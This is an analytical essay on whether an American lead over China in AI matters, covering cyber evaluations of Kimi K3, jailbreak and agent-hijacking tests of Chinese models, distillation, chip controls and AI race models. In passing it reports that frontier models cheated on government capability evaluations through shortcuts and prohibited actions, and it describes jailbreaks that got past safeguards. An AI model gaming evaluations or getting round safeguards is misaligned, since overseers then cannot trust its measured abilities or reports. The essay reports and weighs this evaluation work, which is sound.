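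Cyberattacks are the most plausible exception to Ding's timetable, because they need no factory and few soldiers. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a simulated corporate network to attack. The exercise had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

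The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone gave it access and told it to. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that it could cripple a power grid. Even so, little time may pass between a model's release and its use in attacks. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within eleven days of launching it. Anyone with enough computing power could then have run it, whether or not the PLA had reorganised itself.

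Ding sees "some validity" in Anthropic's warning that the CCP would have had first access to a Chinese Mythos Preview, because Chinese regulations require companies to report certain software vulnerabilities to the government. But it is unclear which companies and flaws the regulations cover, and he cites doubts in one study about whether the responsible ministry could handle all the reports. He is also unconvinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Still, a government could exploit a period of exclusive access before defenders had fixed anything. This danger depends most clearly on who is ahead, of all the military dangers in the May paper.

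### Lead in what?

Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, argued that people who warn of a Chinese lead seldom say what China would be leading in. He was answering Dario Amodei's September essay, which said that a Chinese lead would allow projects associated with the CCP to dominate democracies militarily, but his question also applies to the May paper. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and a country could be ahead in cyber offence but behind in defence.

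Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that America can't stop developing AI while China continues, and that democracies need enough capability to defend themselves. But he wants anyone who claims that a lead is dangerous to identify a specific advantage that would work outside a benchmark, defeat the other side's countermeasures, be available in quantity and last beyond the next model release.

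The May paper partly meets this demand. Its four fronts separate the quality of models from adoption at home and sales abroad, and it uses Mythos Preview as an example of a specific advantage, the ability to find and combine software flaws. It is much vaguer about drones and targeting, where Anthropic names capabilities without explaining how a better model would produce enough aircraft, trained units and supplies to win a war.

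Bauschard similarly complains that Amodei risks reducing national power to the quality of AI models. A drone force also needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and supply lines. This point can support either side. Tarun Chhabra told the Senate in 2025 that China's manufacturing and defence industries were more than twice the size of America's. If industry matters as much as Bauschard thinks, a narrow American lead in models might not offset China's industrial advantage, which is close to what Amodei has feared since January 2025.

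Bauschard's best question is why we should assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, alliances and armies. Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he treats the same systems as tools the state can control. The reply to Ding has the same weakness, because AI that improves itself fast enough to overturn the history of slow diffusion would also be harder to supervise. The faster the progress Anthropic assumes, the more dangerous both a Chinese lead and an American lead look.

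Amodei's partial answer is that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing. This answer depends on whether Chinese laboratories are more careless.

### How careless are Chinese laboratories?

According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. These figures count only what laboratories disclose, so one that tests its models thoroughly but keeps the results private is counted the same as one that never tests. They are good evidence that outsiders can't check Chinese laboratories' safety work, but weaker evidence that the laboratories aren't doing any.

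A former State Department official wrote in Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* that American developers conduct rigorous evaluations and publish extensive documentation, while Chinese developers do neither. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety* reported that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, along with test results. It also reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them, and that compliance was patchy worldwide.

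The best-known figure comes from a September 2025 report by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI's testers combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of these requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in the evaluation.

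The evaluators worked for a government with a stake in the answer. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published the findings with a statement from the commerce secretary that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to want other tests, but presentation can't explain a gap of 86 percentage points. The result still covers only one company's models under one kind of attack, and it doesn't show how often R1-0528 would have refused the same requests asked plainly. Developers can also add protection afterwards. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a modified version of R1, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

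To show that the problem had continued, Anthropic cited an independent assessment from April 2026 of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. The assessors found that it failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "at a far higher rate than US frontier models". Anthropic doesn't give the rates, so the May paper doesn't show how large the difference was.

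Newer measurements are more mixed. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, within weeks of its release in June 2026. It wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried each one with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of the requests in both cases, and that the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. None of the 31 public agent-hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it.

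The same model never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, though those tasks didn't state a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the details were correct, so the test doesn't show how useful the answers would be to someone making a weapon.

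GLM-5.2 withstood jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 had the year before. This doesn't prove that Chinese safeguards are improving, because the models come from different companies and CAISI may not have used the same questions for both. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 is less encouraging, since the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so that test doesn't compare how readily each side's models refuse.

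Tests of refusal also understate the danger of open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can modify it to stop refusing. CAISI describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound for this reason. It ran the model on its own servers and noted that Z.ai's online service might behave differently. It tested the American models with the extra filters that ordinary users encounter. The comparison fairly reflects what a criminal could get from each country's models, but it doesn't measure how hard each company tried to prevent misuse.

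Chinese laboratories do safety work, but much of it is meant to satisfy regulators. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, said that frontier laboratories there generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Regulators concentrate on keeping politically sensitive material out of models' output. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A Chinese model could pass its domestic tests by avoiding forbidden topics and still help someone develop a dangerous pathogen.

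This has begun to change. In February 2026 a state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, found that binding Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting made Chinese firms more accountable than Western ones on some indicators. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) said that companies' safety frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

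American models also misbehave in ways that a jailbreak test doesn't measure. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the British government's testers found cheating in every capability evaluation they ran. In the cybersecurity tests, a model has to find strings of text hidden in a simulated environment. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models examined tried to find them through shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs. None of the five models was Chinese, so the result can't show whether American or Chinese models cheat more.

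Cheating tests measure whether a model breaks the rules while working for an honest user. They are more relevant to the fear of losing control of AI than jailbreak tests, which measure whether a model helps a malicious user.

In May 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, reported a similar split across the frontier models that Concordia monitors. Safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. The government tests suggest that American companies are better at preventing misuse, but none of the tests shows that American models are safer on loss of control.

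A Chinese lead would make the misuse problem worse if the world's most capable model were open-weight and poorly protected. People can already misuse Chinese models in some of these ways, even though CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. But a Chinese company that pulled ahead might keep its best work private, as Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have begun to do. A closed model would be harder for criminals to alter, which would reduce the danger from careless release. It would also let the company and the Chinese government control who could use it, which would increase the danger from exclusive state access.

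### The futures between the two scenarios

Ding calls Anthropic's two scenarios a false dichotomy. He argues that they assume an all-American set of AI products competing with an all-Chinese one. In practice, companies mix American and Chinese products. Perplexity, an American company, has let its subscribers use the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

Anthropic can reply that the scenarios are hypothetical and meant to illustrate how policy might matter. Two contrasting stories are a reasonable way to explain a choice to busy legislators. But the May paper also says that this year's decisions "will determine the future of transformative AI", and to support that claim the scenarios would have to be more than illustrations.

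Each scenario combines outcomes that could happen separately. Anthropic discusses three of its fronts in detail: model quality, adoption at home and distribution abroad. If either country could lead on each, there are eight possible combinations, but the May paper describes only two. In one, America leads on all three. In the other, it has slightly better models but loses on adoption and distribution.

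Given the evidence on diffusion, several combinations missing from Anthropic's two scenarios look at least as likely. America could keep a small lead in models and adopt them faster than China, as it did with cloud computing. China could sell more AI to poorer countries while its own businesses lagged in adopting it. Both countries could have transformative models by 2028 but need another decade to put them to use in their armies and economies. Ding says he could sketch more likely scenarios than Anthropic's two but doesn't, which leaves his objection less developed than it could be.

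Neither scenario shows China ahead, so Anthropic never describes what the CCP would do with a lead in 2028. Both scenarios also omit the possibility that an American lab loses control of its own model, although Anthropic exists largely because its founders feared something like that.

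## How large is the American lead, and would tighter controls widen it?

By late 2026, most independent estimates put the best public Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Tighter controls on chips and copying would probably widen that gap, and there are signs that they began to in the autumn. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months is harder to support, especially the upper half. In December, Anthropic's own scientists published figures that complicate its claim that chips decide the contest.

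### Months and chips

Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more at present, and at 12 to 24 months with new policy. It also cited large American advantages in compute, but these are ratios of processing power, so an 11-fold advantage in chips doesn't translate directly into a number of months.

Anthropic didn't say how anyone had arrived at "several months". Analysts usually estimate the lead by looking up when an American model first reached a new Chinese model's score. Anthropic showed no calculation for its forecast of 12 to 24 months, which depends on Washington cutting off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation attacks.

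The compute figures are easier to trace. An analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product roadmaps projected that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce 4 per cent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That ratio could halve without any fall in Huawei's output if Nvidia's grew fast enough. The comparison omits the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent, so it overstates China's shortage. It also omits the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which add to America's advantage.

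Anthropic's 11-fold figure is also a forecast. It comes from a study of how much compute America would have, compared with China's AI sector, if Washington tightened its restrictions as Anthropic was asking.

Other measures of the lead in computing power give different ratios. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compared only the leading laboratories and found that the American ones had about 16 times as much compute, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026). IFP's ratio is probably the most relevant to who has the best model, because a handful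 of companies train all the frontier models.

### The gap in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, close to CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4. CAISI also found V4 more economical than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, according to Инк, a Russian business magazine, so customers who care mostly about cost might accept the lag.

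Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's figure. Charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. An unreleased model does little for American businesses or soldiers, but the company can use it to help build its next model.

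The most serious challenge to the idea of a comfortable American lead came in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight system, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. It uses only 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks for any one request, which makes it cheaper to run. Moonshot's own benchmark results put it close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and ahead of both on some coding tests.

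Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, placed Kimi K3 third in the world that month. The Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind newer American models. It also quoted Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, calling the gap "narrow and fragile".

Government testers found a larger gap in cyberattack ability. The British and American institutes gave the models 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measured how far each got towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 per cent and the leading American models 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most severe kind of exploit, which gives an attacker full control of the target, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

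In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 to be at least four months behind overall, and most likely six. He noted that its preliminary score on Epoch's general index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. The model surprised many people, but Chinese progress hadn't sped up on that measure.

Some widely quoted figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with America. The British institute estimated that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the gap at six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief*, but only for cybersecurity. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures are a reasonable guide to China's public models, but they exclude anything that Chinese laboratories haven't released.

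By contrast, Bloomberg Intelligence reported in the autumn that Chinese models trailed by only 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. On one benchmark, LiveBench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

A percentage difference in test scores is a poor measure of a lead in time, because strong models score close together near the top of a test and a few points can represent months of work. A broader index gave almost the opposite picture in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The index's publisher had just changed its method in a way that set Chinese models back slightly, but this is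 unlikely to explain most of the 18-point gap.

The gap seems to have narrowed between early 2025 and the summer of 2026, and may have widened since. Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months. Mowshowitz adds that the months are "denser now", meaning that AI improves more in each one, so a six-month lead in 2026 may mean a bigger difference in ability than a longer lead did before.

A trailing model can still be dangerous. Epoch found that GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws by analyzing security patches that hadn't yet reached users.

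### What distillation can copy

In distillation, a company trains its model on the replies of a rival's stronger model. The replies give it examples of skilled work, such as how the stronger model plans a program, which tools it uses and how it recovers from a mistake. The company doesn't get the rival's parameters or training data, and it still needs a capable model of its own to train. Anthropic says it also needs a minimum amount of compute, so chip controls could make distillation less effective.

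Anthropic's February 2026 accusation against three Chinese developers is based on the company's own account of its traffic. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in that account came from MiniMax and focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps with little supervision. ChinaTalk describes a campaign by Alibaba, reported in September, of 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total.

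These counts measure how hard a company tried to copy a model, but not how much it gained. In the most careful estimate of that gain, IFP calculated that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces that lead by about six and a half months.

The evidence behind the second number is thin. It comes partly from experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1. DeepSeek could show those models all of R1's reasoning, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

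Kimi K3 probably benefited from this kind of copying. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the model's improvement but doesn't come close to explaining all of it, and that the model's size explains much of it.

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves effort by staying close behind the leader. A laboratory a few months behind can buy the same training data for a fraction of the original price, read about techniques that others have shown to work and avoid repeating their failed experiments. It may also benefit from spying. Stopping distillation entirely would leave most of these advantages in place.

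American companies have already made distillation harder without a new law. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell customers' prompts and the replies as training data.

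Coding ability is particularly hard to protect from distillation. A programmer who uses Claude has to see the code it writes and the actions it takes, even if its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese laboratory can train on those actions, run the code to check that it works and then let its own model practise further. Distillation may therefore be most useful for the skill that matters most in building better AI and in breaking into software.

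Critics of Anthropic's position on distillation mostly object to the remedy. According to Jeffrey Ding in ChinAI, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, argued that Anthropic's broad language could hurt the domestic AI industry. Training one model on another's outputs is routine, including at American start-ups and universities. If Congress outlawed every use of outputs that the largest companies' terms of service forbid, those companies could decide who was allowed to compete with them.

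A law against fraudulent accounts and disguised identities would avoid most of this problem. Anthropic's definition of a distillation attack involves such accounts, but Congress might write a broader definition.

Ding lists Chinese laboratories' dependence on distillation among Anthropic's unfounded assumptions but offers no evidence against it. He cites Lambert and remarks that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books may not be the right one to complain. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show that the copying was small or useless.

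### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Anthropic cites American government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that American companies are barred from selling to China. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of supplying such chips to China "huge, really huge". Executives have a commercial reason to want more chips, but they probably wouldn't spend money and take legal risks to get chips they didn't need.

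By November 2026, the Commerce Department had begun to close the loophole that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad, tightening its rules on how data centres in the region rent out computing power to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg and Reuters, reported that data centres there had spare capacity and that the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had allegedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

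This is the closest thing so far to a test of Anthropic's first proposal, and the early results favour Anthropic. But American laboratories also strengthened their defences against distillation and released better models during the same months, so nobody can yet say how much of any widening of the lead is due to the chips.

The White House has also loosened the controls. In December 2025, days after Tarun Chhabra asked senators to keep Nvidia's H200 from China, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 is older than Nvidia's best chips but much better than most of what China can make. In January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted case-by-case review of applications to export it.

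In Anthropic's darker scenario, Chinese companies use American chips at home, whether bought under licence, smuggled or rented. That lets China export its own older chips to data centres in poorer countries, where they run cheap Chinese models. Licensed sales could therefore help China win customers abroad even if they did little for its best laboratories. The size of either effect depends on how many chips Nvidia delivers.

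If IFP is right, ending distillation would restore a lead of about 13 months, just above the bottom of Anthropic's range. ChinaTalk similarly estimates a lead of 13 to 14 months if China couldn't draft at all. To lead by 24 months, the United States would need a much larger advantage in compute or some other advantage.

### Does compute decide the contest?

Anthropic's May paper says that most gains in AI have historically come from using more compute, and that talent, data and better algorithms are each "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, agrees that advanced chips and memory are China's main constraint. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that China's abundant electricity helps it run less efficient chips but can't make up for the advanced ones it lacks.

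Less than seven months after the May paper, Anthropic's chief science officer gave a different account of recent progress. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities, while compute remained perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Algorithmic progress means getting better results from the same chips by improving model design, data and training methods.

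Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. By rough arithmetic, about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 design, could do 10^26 calculations in a little over three months at 40 per cent of their rated speed. A large Chinese company could probably rent that many chips if it couldn't buy them.

The word "most" is an important caveat. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the figure as very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If so, the very best models, which a lead depends on, still need more compute than most of the others.

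Kaplan compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which did almost equally well in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Yet o3 scored 149 on the version of Epoch's index that Anthropic uses, and GPT-4o scored 127, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

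Reinforcement learning also needs chips. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026.

The two Anthropic publications don't flatly contradict each other, since the May paper described more than a decade and Kaplan described recent years. Anthropic also argued in May that algorithms are no substitute for compute, because laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Kaplan still ranks compute highly for that reason. But a legislator who read only the May paper could easily conclude that fewer chips lead directly to worse models, and the December figures suggest that link is weaker.

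Faster algorithmic progress also reduces the lead, in months, that a given advantage in chips provides. Suppose two countries use the same methods, but one has *R* times as many chips. The follower can match one of the leader's models once better methods have cut the compute that model requires by a factor of *R*. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, this takes log *R* ÷ log *g* years.

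Estimates of *g* vary a lot. An older study, which covered only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, found a threefold fall each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a fall of 16- to 60-fold among the models that used the least compute to reach a level of ability others had already reached. That rate is the most relevant to a follower, though it probably includes some of the benefit of distillation.

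| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lead from an 11-fold advantage | Lead from a 16-fold advantage | Advantage needed for a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 26 months | 30 months | 9-fold |
| 6-fold | 16 months | 19 months | 36-fold |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 12 months | 256-fold |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 8 months | 3,600-fold |

This crude calculation holds China's stock of chips fixed, and the lead would be shorter if that stock grew. It also assumes China has the same methods as America, and the lead would be longer if American laboratories kept theirs secret. At Epoch's sixfold rate, Anthropic's 11-fold advantage gives a lead of about 16 months, well within the company's range. A lead of 24 months would require a 36-fold advantage, which is conceivable only if Chinese laboratories had to rely almost entirely on domestic chips. At MIRI's rates, no plausible chip policy would produce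 a two-year lead.

If better methods account for most of the recent gains, keeping them secret may matter as much as controlling chips. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A Chinese laboratory that obtained those methods through spying could need far fewer chips. Yet the May paper's proposals on protecting American innovations cover access to models and distillation, not theft of research from inside the laboratories.

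Some observers think scarcity will force Chinese laboratories to find better methods. Moonshot says that design changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute and data into ability. That gain is impressive but far too small to offset a 16-fold disadvantage. American laboratories can also adopt published improvements, and they can run many more experiments.

The simple calculation leaves out Anthropic's best argument for a longer lead, that an advantage in compute compounds as AI models do more of the research. McCandlish expects that AI's growing role in research could speed up progress even if training runs don't get much larger. But faster progress also reduces the compute a follower needs, so it isn't obvious that the gap in months would grow.

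Outsiders can do little to check how strong the compounding is. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution for a company worried about competitors, but it means the public has to take an important part of the argument on trust.

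### China's own chips

Export controls may also encourage China to make better chips, one of the downsides that Ding thinks matter more if AI is slow to change national power. If transformative AI arrives by 2028 and spreads quickly, a few years of Chinese weakness could be decisive, and it would hardly matter if China had excellent chips by 2036. If AI takes ten years or more to have its main effects, China could by then have its own high-end chips and supply chains that no longer depend on American or allied companies, so later controls would have little to restrict.

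Anthropic replies that China's drive to make its own chips began before the controls. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national investment fund for the industry years earlier. Anthropic adds that China still can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale and has no access to the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Chinese cloud executive it quotes also dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's move to self-sufficiency. If he is right, selling China more chips wouldn't keep it dependent.

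The controls didn't start the drive, as this reply shows, but they could still have accelerated it. State money can build factories, but Chinese developers had little reason to struggle with Huawei's chips until they could no longer buy Nvidia's. In September 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would work with Huawei on software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, and it has been moving its code away from CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use. Each company that makes this change creates tools that other Chinese developers can use.

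On the May paper's timescale, Anthropic has the stronger argument, because software tools can't make up for a shortage of chips within two years. Its case is weaker over a longer period, and Anthropic itself says the contest has no finish line. The Huawei forecast it relies on stops in 2027, and Anthropic offers no estimate of what China's chipmakers could produce in the 2030s, with or without the controls.

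## Is a large lead safer than a close race?

In the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, a bigger lead allows the leader to be more careful, as Anthropic claims. Reducing hostility between the rivals works just as well, which supports Anthropic's critics. The lead that matters in the model is over the nearest rival, which for a leading American laboratory is probably another American laboratory. In some later models, a country that is behind but still has a chance of winning may take the greatest risks.

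### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, which depends only on the winner's own precautions.

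Building a safe AI first is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams can see one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*. It could instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is the better choice when

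*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest level that doesn't tempt the runner-up to cut corners, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses *s* = 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. The runner-up then gets 0.3 whether it waits or overtakes. If the leader chose *s* = 0.8, the runner-up would get 0.48 by waiting and 0.6 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

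The model doesn't measure leads in months, but its units can be converted. Dropping from complete safety to none raises a team's score by 1, so a lead of 1 equals all the time a team could save by abandoning its precautions. If that were five years, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 12-month lead would be 0.2.

| Lead in months | Δ | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
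| 6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 24 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 24 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

With these numbers, moving from the bottom of Anthropic's target range to the top removes the danger completely. Halving enmity would do the same without lengthening the lead. If enmity doubles along with the lead, the leader is no safer than before, so a policy that holds China back but makes it more hostile could achieve nothing. The model can't show whether export controls or talk of winning have that effect.

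The formula includes only the runner-up's enmity. If America is ahead, that means how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be, and Washington's fear of a Chinese victory isn't included. Amodei's assurance in 2025 that he didn't want to crush America's adversaries could therefore help, if Chinese leaders believed it. Armstrong and his co-authors recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging rival projects.

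The five-year figure also matters a great deal. If abandoning every precaution would save only six months, then in the model a six-month lead would be enough for complete safety at any level of enmity. A two-year lead is worth more than a six-month lead only if making AI safe takes a long time.

### When rivals can't see the gap

Jeffrey Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer. In a ChinAI footnote, he supports his doubt by citing *Racing to the Precipice*, which says that adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capability is low, but that "at higher capability, the effect is reversed".

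That passage is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead, and it applies only when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With *n* teams, a team with capability *c* then chooses a safety level *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk, and a dangerous winner is likely only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities vary widely, five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

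For example, if enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, skipping precautions matters more in deciding who wins, and the chance of disaster rises to 56 per cent with two teams and 72 per cent with five.

Ding could have made a better point from the same formula, which doesn't contain Δ. A leader that can't see how far ahead it is has no reason to relax. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gave the Manhattan Project as an example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and urged the American government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The government pressed on, partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein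 later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Emery-Xu and his colleagues also added luck to the original model, so that the team with the highest score doesn't always win. They found that states may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but may drastically cut safety if they learn they are close. Anthropic fears that close rivals will cut safety, so this finding gives some support to its view of close races. On balance, open information is safer than private information unless a small advantage nearly guarantees victory.

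However, decisive races are usually more dangerous in their model. If Chinese leaders believe, as Anthropic does, that America could lock in its lead, they have more reason to take risks now.

Anyone can test the models that America and China release, but American laboratories hold back stronger ones. This hides part of the gap between the two countries and makes it harder for either to know when it can safely slow down.

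### A runner-up with little to lose

In the original model, the runner-up's threat to cut corners affects the leader, but the runner-up never carries it out, though a real one might. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can each deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it deploys at once despite the risk. The shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up.

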